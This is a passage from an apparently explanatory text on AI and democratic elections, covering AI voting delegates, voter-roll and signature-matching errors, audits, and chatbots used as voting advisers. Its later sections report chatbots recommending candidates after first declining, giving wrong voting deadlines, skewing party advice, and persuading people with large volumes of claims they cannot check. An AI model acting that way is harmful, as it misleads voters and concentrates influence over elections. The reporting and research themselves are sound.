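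Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo trained language models to predict people's policy choices in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024). Volunteers had compared policies from the programmes of the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election, Lula and Bolsonaro. The models correctly predicted choices they had not been shown 69% to 76% of the time, whereas guessing would be right about half the time. They also beat a rule that assumed people always prefer their own candidate's policies, so they had picked up some views that cross party lines.

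At that accuracy, an AI delegate casting 40 votes a year would get about 10 to 12 wrong. The models also predicted liberal and college-educated participants more accurately than others, so a delegate would represent other citizens less faithfully.

The best argument for delegates is that many people are not represented at all in decisions below the level of a general election. A city may ask residents to choose among a hundred budget projects, and a nurse who works nights is unlikely to read about all of them. A delegate could give her some influence for very little money or time. The Brazilian results also support a more modest use, in which a city could estimate what absent residents might want and leave the voting to people. When the researchers knew the choices of fewer than about 30% to 40% of participants, adding the models' predictions to those choices gave a better estimate of the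 whole group's preferences than the choices alone.

Individual mistakes may also cancel out. Imagine a referendum in which a million citizens use delegates and 52% of them favour a new tram line. If each delegate independently has a 25% chance of voting the wrong way, the expected share in favour is

$$0.52 \times 0.75 + 0.48 \times 0.25 = 51\%$$

The tram line still wins, almost certainly, even though about 250,000 delegates have misrepresented their owners.

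But delegates built on one model will often make the same mistake. If the model misreads a clause about fares and wrongly turns just 5% of the supporters into opponents, the result is

$$0.52 \times 0.95 = 49.4\%$$

Now 26,000 errors defeat the tram line because they are all in the same direction. *LLM Voting* (Yang et al., 2024) compared GPT-4 and LLaMA-2 with people in a voting experiment and found reasons to expect shared errors. The order of the options influenced the models' votes, and the paper concluded that such models could make collective outcomes less diverse. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better, but the number of independent errors matters less than whether the remaining errors lean in one direction.

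Even a perfectly accurate prediction of people's views would miss how those views can change when people think about a question. A shopkeeper might oppose the tram line in a questionnaire in March, then support it in June after an engineer explained at a public meeting where the stops would go. Her delegate would still vote on her March views. If most citizens used delegates, nobody would have much reason to hold the meeting. One remedy is to show her each vote in advance and let her change it, but after dozens of votes that looked right she might stop checking, like the reviewers described earlier.

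Whoever runs the AI delegates would also have a prediction of each citizen's vote on every issue, which would weaken the secret ballot. Chatbots that only advise people on how to vote raise some of the same problems, but the person still marks the ballot.

### Voters who can be copied

Some philosophers have considered what would happen if an AI system had a vote of its own, rather than voting on a person's behalf. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom argue that future digital minds could have strong moral claims. But they also argue that giving each of them a vote would break the principle of one person, one vote, because software can be copied quickly and cheaply.

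For example, a country with one million human voters might give a vote to one conscious AI system, which would hardly affect elections. But if the system's owner then made two million copies, each as conscious as the original and also given a vote, the copies would hold two thirds of the votes and could win even if every human voted against them. They would not need to conspire, because they would start with the same values. If human voters split 60% to 40%, 200,001 copies would be enough to reverse the result.

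Copies of an AI voter could appear the week before an election and vote as a block, whereas a child takes about 18 years to become a voter and often disagrees with her parents.

Something like this has already happened without AI. Newark, Delaware, used to let companies that owned property vote in local referendums. One property manager cast 31 votes, one for each company he controlled, and the city changed its rules after this came to light in 2019. The problem was the number of voters one person could produce, since companies are also cheap to create.

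Every possible remedy has a drawback. A country could limit copying, but it would have to inspect privately owned computers and decide what to do about copies made abroad. It could let all the copies share a single vote, which protects the human majority but gives each copy one two-millionth of a vote. That might be fair on the day of copying, when they are identical, but after ten years of different work and experiences they could disagree as much as siblings do. If small changes to a system were enough to earn a new vote, its owner would make them to get more votes. The country could also restrict voting to humans, at the risk of permanently excluding beings whose interests matter. Shulman and Bostrom show that equal votes are incompatible with unlimited copying, and their argument does not depend on whether any AI system is conscious today.

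### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states have already denied AI legal personhood, the status that lets an entity hold rights and duties of its own. Idaho passed such a law in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Utah's law forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI, animals, plants or bodies of water. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from serving as company directors, which would rule out an appointment like SKAI's in that state.

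These laws have little direct effect on elections, because American voters have to be citizens anyway. Companies, for example, are legal persons but cannot vote for a governor. The laws have a more practical effect on who is responsible for harm. If an AI system were a legal person, the company that built it could try to blame the system, and the victim might be left with a claim against a defendant that owns nothing.

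The opposing view is that a legislature cannot make a system nonsentient by declaring it so. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious or strongly agentic in the near future, and that companies should start assessing them for this. It does not claim that any system already is. If one were, it would have a political claim under the familiar democratic principle that a decision should take into account the interests of everyone it affects. A law on when companies may delete AI systems, for example, could determine whether a sentient system continues to exist.

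Legal scholars have mostly discussed more limited rights. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) cites a 1992 article in which Lawrence Solum considered legal personhood for AI and rejected it for the technology of that time, but left the question open for later systems. It also cites Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue for giving AI systems private-law rights to encourage them to cooperate with humans. Private law covers matters such as contracts and property, so a system could have these rights without being able to vote.

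A sentient AI system could have a political claim without having a vote. Governments must consider children's interests, for example, and adults represent them. A court could similarly appoint a guardian to speak for the AI system, and copying the system would not increase the guardian's influence in elections. But the guardian would have trouble finding out what the system wanted, because its developer could have trained it to say that it was content or that it favoured lower taxes on AI companies. A vote based on those statements might reflect the developer's wishes instead of the system's.

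## Automated voter rolls, ballot checks and vote counting

Software already helps decide whether a citizen's vote counts. She has to be on the electoral register, officials may check her identity or signature, and a person or machine has to count her ballot. Software can go wrong at every stage, though little of it is AI.

| Stage | How the software decides | What an error can do | What can reveal the error |
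|---|---|---|---|
| Voter register | Usually fixed matching rules, sometimes statistical matching | Remove or challenge an eligible voter | A letter to the voter, or her visit to the polls |
| Signature on a postal ballot | Machine learning (AI) in some large counties, people elsewhere | Help reject a genuine ballot, or accept a forged one | A notice to the voter, if she gets one in time |
| Counting | Mostly fixed rules for reading marks on paper | Change many votes at once | A hand check of the paper ballots |

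### How matching names creates false matches

Americans who move to another state often stay registered in their old one. *Cross-State Strategic Voting* (Dahl, Engelberg and colleagues, 2023) estimates that 3% of US voters are registered in two states. Election officials have good reason to compare voter rolls across states, because outdated entries send ballots to the wrong addresses and could let someone vote twice.

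The simplest comparison follows a fixed rule, which treats two records as the same person if they share a first name, a last name and a date of birth. But a large population contains many such coincidences. In a group of only 23 people, the chance that two share a birthday is above 50%, a familiar result that the blogger hartkp, in *Birthday Paradox on steroids*, applies to voter fraud. Among n people with the same name and year of birth, the expected number of pairs that share a birthday by chance is about

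$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{365}$$

If 100 women called Maria Garcia were born in 1970, about 14 of the 4,950 possible pairs would share a date of birth. Real birthdays also cluster, which makes such coincidences more common. In *One Person, One Vote* (2020), Goel, Meredith and colleagues found that voters called June were often born in June, and voters called Josefina were often born on 19 March, their name day.

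Goel and colleagues used these patterns to estimate how many people voted twice in the 2012 presidential election. In about 104 million voting records, they found 763,133 pairs with the same name and date of birth, then subtracted the pairs they expected by chance. About 21,700 remained, so roughly 97% of the pairs were two different people. For the whole electorate, they estimated about one double voter in 4,000.

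Even that figure may be too high, because clerks sometimes credit a vote to the wrong person. A North Carolina legislator once seemed to have voted in two states because his mother had signed next to his old entry in South Carolina's poll book. Goel and colleagues calculated that such mistakes in 1.3% of records would explain nearly all the apparent double votes.

They also obtained data from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, which Kansas ran for a group of states. In 2012 the program applied the fixed rule to more than 45 million registrations and flagged more than a million. It sent Iowa 100,140 pairs, but only 34,900 included the last four digits of both people's Social Security numbers. The digits agreed in 25,987 of those pairs, so about three quarters of the checkable matches were correct.

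Even a correct match doesn't show which registration to cancel. Crosscheck recommended cancelling the older one, and Indiana largely wrote this into law. But a voter who moves away and later returns may be using the older registration, and states differ in which date they record for a registration. Among the 25,987 confirmed pairs, someone had voted with both registrations in seven cases and with only the older one in 2,542. Cancelling the older registration would have put more than 300 legitimate votes at risk for each double vote it prevented. If double voting were ten times as common, the ratio would still be about 36 to one. In 2019, a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking Indiana's law.

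Statistical matching can use more information, such as addresses and driving licences, and allow for misspellings, but it makes mistakes too. Huber, Meredith and colleagues (2021), in *The racial burden of voter list maintenance errors*, studied people in Wisconsin whom a multistate matching service had listed as having probably moved. At least 4% later voted from the address they had supposedly left, and minority voters were twice as likely as white voters to do so.

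### Citizenship checks through SAVE

In 2025, the US government began helping states check the citizenship of everyone on their voter lists. It used Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements (SAVE), a 40-year-old system for checking whether immigrants qualify for public benefits. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security linked SAVE to Social Security records and let states upload their entire lists. NPR's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) explains that states can look up a voter by name, date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. SAVE searches existing records and does not use AI to predict who is a citizen.

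By late August 2025, SAVE had identified 96.3% of the voters it checked as citizens and 0.04% as noncitizens, according to a document that ProPublica reported on. For another 3.1%, it could not find the person or needed more information. A year later, the government told the Supreme Court that SAVE had checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, or about one in 2,270.

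Some of those people were citizens. SAVE may still list someone as a noncitizen after she has naturalised, because records are often out of date. In Boone County, Missouri, the second person on the list was a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony, according to ProPublica's *Not ready for prime time* (2026). The Arizona figures in the table come from Human Rights Watch's *US* (2026).

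| Place | Voters flagged | What later checks found |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2,724 of about 18 million | About 20% were citizens, whom officials reinstated |
| Boone County, Missouri | 74 | More than half were citizens |
| Maricopa County, Arizona | 207 | At least 52 of the first 60 investigated were citizens |

About 545 citizens in Texas were wrongly flagged, which is one in 33,000 of the state's voters but one in five of the people who received a letter doubting their citizenship. One in five is a minimum, since citizens who never answered the letter could still be off the voter list. Texas referred 117 cases for investigation of possible illegal voting.

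The organisations suing over SAVE said in September 2026 that the government had not released the system's overall error rate. US Citizenship and Immigration Services, which runs SAVE, reported to Congress that accuracy had fallen from 99% to 98%. But The Washington Times (2026) points out that this figure covers only the manual checks staff make after SAVE flags someone.

Texas gave flagged voters 30 days to prove their citizenship before counties cancelled their registration. As under Australia's Robodebt scheme, the person had to disprove the computer's result. Voters whose registration was cancelled could get it back immediately by showing proof to county officials or at a polling place, according to KERA News (2025). This helps voters who have a passport at home, but more than 9% of respondents in a Brennan Center survey cited by Human Rights Watch had no proof of citizenship readily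 available.

Texas could have checked more of the flagged voters itself. The Texas Tribune reported that the state's elections director later told counties that records at another state agency confirmed the citizenship of some of them. Missouri had counties temporarily stop flagged people from voting before anyone had confirmed the results. In Maricopa County, some citizens did not regain their eligibility until Arizona's attorney general sued.

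The timing of voter checks matters as much as their accuracy. North Carolina wrote to nearly 1,400 flagged voters two days before early voting began in October 2026. They could still vote, but Human Rights Watch feared that the letters' vague wording would deter some of them from voting. A federal judge had blocked the expanded version of SAVE, the federal system for checking citizenship, in June. The Supreme Court lifted that order in September while the case continued. Federal law forbids states to remove voters systematically within 90 days of a federal election, but the Court's majority noted that the law permits inquiries into individuals.

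Officials who support SAVE argue that it finds ineligible voters and increases public confidence. Kansas's secretary of state, Scott Schwab, called it "one of the most important tools states have to verify voter information", according to PBS. Better data seem to help. In 2019, Texas used outdated records to flag 95,000 voters, many of them naturalised citizens, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). SAVE flagged about 3% as many. If officials checked every match against local records before restricting anyone, they could keep most of the benefit with much less harm to citizens.

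Errors can also keep people from getting onto the voter rolls in the first place. By September 2026, an error at the Texas Department of Public Safety had left voter applications unsent to the counties that process them, according to *Error means unknown number of Texas voter registrations haven't been processed yet* (Contreras, 2026). Votebeat's *Texas' backlogged voter applications highlight how difficult it is to register* (2026) put the backlog at 200,000 or more. These applicants could not be registered until a county processed their forms, even though nobody had judged them ineligible.

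### Signature checks on postal ballots

Many American states compare the signature on a postal ballot's envelope with one on file. Some large counties use machine-learning software for this check, so this is where AI most directly affects whether a vote counts. The software scores how similar the two signatures are, and officials set the passing score. In 2020, the software in Clark County, Nevada, which includes Las Vegas, accepted about 30% of signatures, and staff examined the rest.

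If staff review only the envelopes that the software fails to match, the software cannot reject a ballot by itself, but it can accept a forged one. Staff may also start out suspicious of every envelope they see. An office could test for both problems by mixing in some envelopes that the software had passed, without telling staff which ones they were.

According to the US Election Assistance Commission, American officials rejected 0.8% of the postal ballots returned in the 2020 election. They gave a mismatched signature as the reason for about a third of those rejections, or roughly one in every 380 ballots returned. The figure combines decisions by people and by software, and nobody knows how many of the rejected signatures were genuine.

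Experiments give a better idea of how hard judging signatures is. In *Signature Authentication by Forensic Document Examiners* (Kam et al., 2001), professionals and untrained people judged signatures whose origin the researchers knew. The untrained people rejected 26% of the genuine signatures and accepted 6.5% of the forgeries, while the professionals rejected 7% and accepted 0.5%. Election workers reject a far smaller share than either group, presumably because they assume a signature is genuine unless it looks clearly wrong.

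Forged signatures are so rare that most of the ballots rejected by even a careful check will come from legitimate voters. If 20 of 100,000 ballot envelopes had forged signatures and the election office wrongly rejected 0.25% of the genuine ones, it would turn away about 250 legitimate voters and at most 20 forgers. A stricter matching threshold would catch more forgers but also reject more legitimate voters.

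Errors are also unlikely to affect all voters equally. Signatures change with age and illness, and young voters may rarely have signed anything except a touchscreen. In a 2022 audit of Washington State's 2020 election, the state auditor found that officials had rejected Black voters' ballots at four times the rate for white voters. This does not prove that reviewers were biased, since the groups differ in age and voting experience.

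Most states let voters correct a signature problem, often by returning a form with a copy of their identity card, but the election office has to reach them before the deadline. Election officials value signature-matching software partly because it leaves staff more time to contact these voters. The software also applies the same standard to every envelope, which a tired person may not.

### Counting errors in November 2026 and before

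The US midterm elections of 3 November 2026 went fairly smoothly, according to NPR's *Tens of millions cast ballots for midterms despite worries of Trump's interference* (2026). The most prominent technical failure was in Westchester County, New York, where scanners rejected ballots in all but one municipality (Katz, *Programming update led to Westchester election machine problems; county executive ‘furious’*, 2026).

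County officials first blamed the paper ballots for the scanner failures. *New York Investigating Massive Voting Issues In The Hudson Valley* (Welber) reports the state election board's later explanation that a change to one municipality's contest required new programming after staff had tested the equipment. Staff installed it on the early-voting machines and that municipality's machines, but the other scanners kept the original programming and could not recognise the new ballots.

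Scanners in Westchester County rejected ballots they could not read instead of miscounting them, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump allies accuse Democrats of stealing elections after ballot scanner problems*. Voters put their completed ballots into emergency bags, which police escorted to the county's election headquarters for counting. Several prominent supporters of President Trump still alleged fraud, without providing evidence. Officials could answer the allegations by counting the paper ballots, and they were still counting on Wednesday, as CBS News' *Ballots in Westchester County being counted after scanner issue on Election Day* (2026) reported.

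In Broward County, Florida, a faulty safety feature in a new voting system delayed the start of voting by 20 minutes. KSL's *Election Day unfolds with relatively few problems including weather, machine issues* reports that some people left without voting. The county's election supervisor encouraged them to come back, but anyone who didn't return left no paper ballot to count. None of these accounts attributes a failure to AI.

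A similar late change did produce a wrong result in Antrim County, Michigan, in 2020. Staff updated the ballot design in part of the county without updating every machine, and the tallying software then assigned votes to the wrong candidates. The first unofficial count put Joe Biden more than 3,000 votes ahead in a county that Donald Trump had won by about 3,800. Officials noticed the error because the result was implausible for such a Republican area, but an error of 300 votes in a closer county might have looked normal. They corrected the count, and a later hand count of the paper ballots changed the corrected margin by only a dozen votes.

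These failures are a poor argument for counting everything by hand. American ballots can contain dozens of contests, and people make mistakes when they tally thousands of ballots late at night. *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere et al., 2018) compared original counts with later recounts in New Hampshire and Wisconsin and found that scanners were more accurate on average than hand counting. Officials also want a quick result, because a long wait gives rumours time to spread.

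### Software independence and the German ruling

Election officials can use fast machines without having to trust them if the voting system is software-independent. Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced this idea in 2006 to describe systems in which an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable change in the result. The software may still fail, but people can find out by checking evidence that it did not create and cannot alter, such as ballots that voters marked by hand.

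Machines that store votes only in electronic memory leave no paper record for officials to check. In 2006, paperless machines in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no vote for Congress from about 18,000 people who had voted in other contests. The winner's margin in the district was 369 votes. A confusing screen layout is the most likely explanation, but officials had no hand-marked ballots to examine for signs of what those voters had wanted.

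Rivest and Wack also described a stronger version, in which people can correct a wrong result without rerunning the election. Paper ballots can provide this too, if officials keep them safe.

About two million people voted in Germany's 2005 federal election on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. The machines kept no paper record. In March 2009, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that this use of them had been unconstitutional. It held that citizens must be able to check reliably, without special knowledge, the essential steps of an election and how officials determined the result. The court let the 2005 result stand because it had no evidence that the machines had miscounted, and it did not forbid voting machines in general.

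The German court's standard is stricter than software independence. Rivest and Wack accept some systems that use cryptography to prove a count correct, although most voters could not follow the proof and would have to trust a mathematician. The court's rule lets everyone check the count, with some loss of speed and convenience.

### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Paper ballots protect an election only if people check them. In a risk-limiting audit, officials draw ballots at random and examine them by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. If they never get that evidence, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the machine's result. The risk limit is the maximum chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong result. With a 5% limit, if the reported winner is wrong, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand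 count.

Suppose a scanner reports that one of two candidates won by 51% to 49%, a margin of 2%, and the risk limit is 5%. The auditors could use ballot polling, which means checking a sample of the paper ballots. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Mark Lindeman and Philip Stark, 2012) describes a method for this. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 1.02 for each sampled ballot that shows a vote for the reported winner and by 0.98 for each that shows a vote for the loser. They can stop when the result passes 20, which is 1 divided by the risk limit. This example leaves out a small allowance for error that Lindeman and Stark include.

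If the reported result is right, the logarithm of that number grows by about m²/2 per ballot on average. The expected sample is therefore

$$\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{m^2}=\frac{2\times 3.00}{0.02^2}\approx 15{,}000$$

An unlucky run of ballots could make the actual sample much larger.

The auditors need far fewer ballots if the scanner saved a record of how it read each one. In a ballot-level comparison, they draw a paper ballot, find its record and see whether the two agree. Lindeman and Stark's rule for a 10% risk limit is that, with no discrepancies, the sample must be at least 4.8 divided by the margin, or 240 ballots here. Their constant comes from a formula that gives about 6.2 at a 5% limit:

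$$\frac{2.08\times\ln(1/\alpha)}{m}=\frac{2.08\times 3.00}{0.02}\approx 310$$

Here m is the winner's lead divided by all ballots cast, including those left blank in this contest. The auditors must check more ballots if they find that the scanner's record differs from the paper in the winner's favour. By the same rule, they need about 70 more if the scanner recorded a vote for the winner on a blank ballot, and about 350 more if it recorded one on a ballot marked for the loser.

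| Margin | Ballot polling, expected sample | Ballot-level comparison, no discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 62 |
| 2% | 15,000 | 310 |
| 0.5% | 240,000 | 1,240 |

The size of the electorate hardly affects how many ballots an audit must check, so a state with five million voters needs to check about as many as a large city. In a town with 8,000 voters and a margin of 2%, ballot polling would be pointless, and officials might as well count every ballot. Ballot-level comparison also has a practical drawback, because staff must keep the paper ballots in an order that lets them find a particular one.

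It is debatable whether such an audit would satisfy the German court. Any citizen can watch officials roll dice to choose the ballots and can read the marks herself, but she needs some statistics to understand why 310 ballots are enough to check a million. She would not need statistics to follow a full hand count in public.

### Votes that an audit cannot recover

An audit that checks a random sample of paper ballots can confirm the wrong winner if someone added or removed ballots beforehand. Officials therefore have to seal the ballots, record who handles them and check that the number of ballots matches the number of voters.

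A paper ballot can also be wrong when it is printed. Some voters use a touchscreen that prints their choices, and the printout is reliable evidence of those choices only if they read it. Bernhard and colleagues (2020), in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, held a mock election with 241 people in which the machines changed one vote on every printout. Without prompting, only 6.6% of participants reported the error to a poll worker. More did so when poll workers gave them a written list of choices to compare with the printout.

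Even a perfect paper record omits everyone who never cast a ballot that counted. Suppose false matches on the voter register keep 3,000 citizens from voting in a race that a candidate wins by 2,000 votes. An audit would correctly find that the machines had counted the remaining ballots well, but it would not detect the 3,000 missing voters or anyone whose envelope officials had rejected. It also would not show whether a chatbot misled people about the candidates before they voted. Citizens removed because of a false match need to learn of it while they can still register, and they need someone at the election office who can put them back on the list that day.

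## Voters who rely on AI for political information and advice

Even when officials count every ballot correctly, many people may have voted based on bad information. This was possible long before AI, since few voters research every candidate themselves and most rely on newspapers, parties and friends. Some now ask a chatbot. If millions of voters get facts, summaries of the choices and perhaps recommendations from the same few AI systems, the companies that make those systems can change what voters learn by updating a model. Voters would keep formal authority over their ballots but have less effective control if they could not tell when the information was wrong or slanted.

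Before the 2026 US midterms, Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, according to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026). He chose the criteria and the chatbot looked up the candidates. On immigration, it listed Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions but gave less information about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, because it had found less material. It was right not to guess, but Johnson still learned more about one candidate than the other. Several voters told NPR they rely on chatbots for minor races with little news coverage, where a mistake would also be harder to notice.

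### What voters ask and what chatbots answer

In mid-October 2026, 8% of US adults said they were using chatbots for information about the elections, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), a survey of 5,273 people. Of these users, 76% wanted to know where candidates stood, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

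Estimates of how many voters use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton University, cites another estimate that 40% of adults have used AI for election-related information. It adds that 65% of Americans at least sometimes see AI summaries in search results, which reach people who never chose to consult a chatbot.

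How often chatbots recommend a candidate depends on how people ask. Just before the election, the Princeton researchers asked 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races to send a fixed set of questions from their own accounts. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained an outright recommendation. Researchers at Yale instead let about 2,500 regular chatbot users talk to the systems as they normally would, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. When users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended someone in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%.

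The longer conversations probably explain much of this difference, because chatbots often refuse at first but answer when the user persists. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), journalists posed as New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. All five declined at first, but four listed candidates after two or three prompts, sometimes because the "voter" claimed to be in a hurry.

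Wrong information about voting procedures can stop someone from casting a valid vote. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, tested seven AI products in October and found that 13.9% of their answers on how to vote were outdated or inaccurate. It judged that 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. NPR saw Claude give Michigan voters registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. Claude was wrong or outdated on about one voting question in three, and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic, which makes Claude, objected that the researchers ran some tests through a programming interface where key safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had compared the interface with the web version and found similar results.

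### The Dutch test of chatbots as voting advisers

Shortly before the October 2025 general election, the Dutch data protection authority tested chatbots on a harder task, choosing among 15 parties. It gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice. It compared their advice with that of Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that match people's answers on about 30 questions to the parties' positions (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

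The authority's announcement, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. torre.news' *Dutch regulator issues AI election advice warning* notes that polls gave the two parties just over a third of the vote, but that comparison understates how much the chatbots favoured them. The test used equal numbers of profiles for each party, so if every profile fitted its own party best, a perfect adviser would have named these two in only 2/15, or 13%, of cases.

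Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots chose the PVV in 30% of cases and GroenLinks-PvdA in 25%, and neglected the parties in between. They did not clearly favour the left or the right. They almost never suggested the Christian Democrats, even when a profile matched that party exactly. The authority's project manager, Joost van der Burgt, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that a language model may pick whichever party seems a safe choice on the voter's side of politics. This does not explain why the chatbots also often recommended JA21, a fairly new party with less media coverage.

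No real voters took part in the Dutch test, so it cannot show whether anyone followed the chatbots' advice. D66, which the chatbots rarely recommended, later won the most votes.

The problem extends beyond the Netherlands. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a test around the time of Denmark's 2026 election in which chatbots recommended three parties disproportionately often, and some models never put certain large parties first.

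Conventional voting websites are not neutral either. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes research showing that Smartvote, a Swiss site, can give substantially different recommendations depending on small decisions about its questions and how to weight them. Outsiders can examine those decisions, but only the companies that make chatbots might be able to determine why one chose the PVV.

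### Experiments on persuasion

The companies had not set up the chatbots in these tests to favour a party. Two large studies published in December 2025 measured how persuasive AI can be when someone instructs it to be.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 models for about nine minutes, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The models were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims, while tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

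In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the US, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. More than 2,000 Americans took part, and their conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*. The conversations had larger effects on voters than typical video advertisements do.

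Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with human experts. The experts included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

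| Experiment | Immediate change, on a 100-point scale | What remained later |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points on average | 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect after one month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | 3.9 points towards Harris among likely Trump voters; up to 10 points among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland | About a third after one month in the US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 12.9 points for AI and 7.3 for humans, among the 2,782 people surveyed again | 1.9 points for AI and 0.4 for humans after 5 to 10 months |

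The AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while they wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers restricted it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Participants were very poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

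Persuasion can affect behaviour as well as opinions. In a final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers. However, giving an extra 15 pence is a much smaller step than abandoning one's party, and the effect was undetectable when participants got a new bonus about four and a half months later.

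### From a changed attitude to a changed result

The 3.9-point shift measures a change in preference, not the share of people who changed their vote. A Trump supporter who moves a few points towards Harris may still strongly prefer Trump, so Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote. David Rand, a senior author of both studies, told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show* that about one in 25 Americans and one in ten Canadians and Poles switched, but that voting intentions are not actual votes. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), so the effect in a real campaign could differ.

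Whether switched votes change a result depends on how many people the AI reaches and how close the race is. If everyone who switches moves from one leading candidate to the other, the margin changes by

$$2 \times r \times s \times k$$

Here r is the share of voters who have such a conversation, s is the share of them who switch, and k is the share of the effect that lasts until election day. The 2 is there because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other. Suppose that 8% of voters talk to an AI that supports one candidate, one in 25 of them switches, and a third of the effect lasts. The margin then changes by

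$$2 \times 0.08 \times 0.04 \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.2\%$$

In a state with three million voters, that is 6,400 votes, which could reverse only a very close race. If the conversations took place the day before the election and their effect did not fade, the change would be about 0.6%. These assumptions favour the persuader, because the 8% in Pew's survey were using ordinary chatbots that nobody had told to support a candidate. None of the studies of the midterms described above tracked votes, so they cannot show whether chatbots changed any result.

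### Reasons to expect less influence

People have to choose to talk to a chatbot about politics, and the data suggest that most do not. In Verasight's April 2026 poll, *Views on AI in elections*, 63% of US adults said they were uncomfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate. Participants in the experiments were paid, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get strangers to discuss policy for 14 minutes otherwise. But the *Science* study found that a 200-word written message had roughly 70% of the effect of a conversation. If someone slanted the AI summaries in search results, those summaries might therefore sway readers who never chose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

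There is also good evidence that the effects fade. After five to ten months, about 85% of AI's persuasive effect had disappeared. This fading protects voters less when the persuasion happens in the last days of a campaign, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

Rival campaigns using the same tools might cancel out each other's efforts, but participants in these experiments heard only one side of each issue, so it is unclear how much this would protect voters. Rivalry would also do little to restrain a company whose model both campaigns depended on, since, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, that company could decide which positions the model will argue for. Campaigns also compete by writing online material for chatbots to repeat. Abdiaziz Ahmed of the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, told NPR that a chatbot's answer about a candidate may reflect "who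 worked hardest to get into it".

Chatbots can also inform people, though unevenly. Luettgau and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2026, cited by Hackenburg and colleagues) found that conversations with AI increased political knowledge as effectively as searching the internet. Even when instructed to persuade, the models in the *Science* study made accurate claims 81% of the time. In its own tests, the Brennan Center found that chatbots rejected election conspiracy theories even under pressure, but 32.5% of their answers contained at least one factual error, according to Mundo Now's *Voters Turn to AI Ahead of 2026 Elections* (2026). Checking the facts is not always enough, because arguments built on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission", as Rand says in AIhub.

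### A shared model and a partisan newspaper

A widely used AI model resembles a newspaper in some respects. Newspaper owners have long been able to influence millions of voters. A false front-page story reaches every reader at once, and few of them check it. A reader who distrusts one paper can buy another, just as a voter can try a different chatbot.

But anyone can read a newspaper, and a candidate it misreports can demand a correction. A chatbot's answers are private and vary from user to user, so the Princeton researchers had to recruit volunteers and install software in their browsers to see them. They found that when ChatGPT could draw on its memory of a user, its answers leaned slightly (0.10 standard deviations) towards that user's own party, which a candidate would have had no way of seeing.

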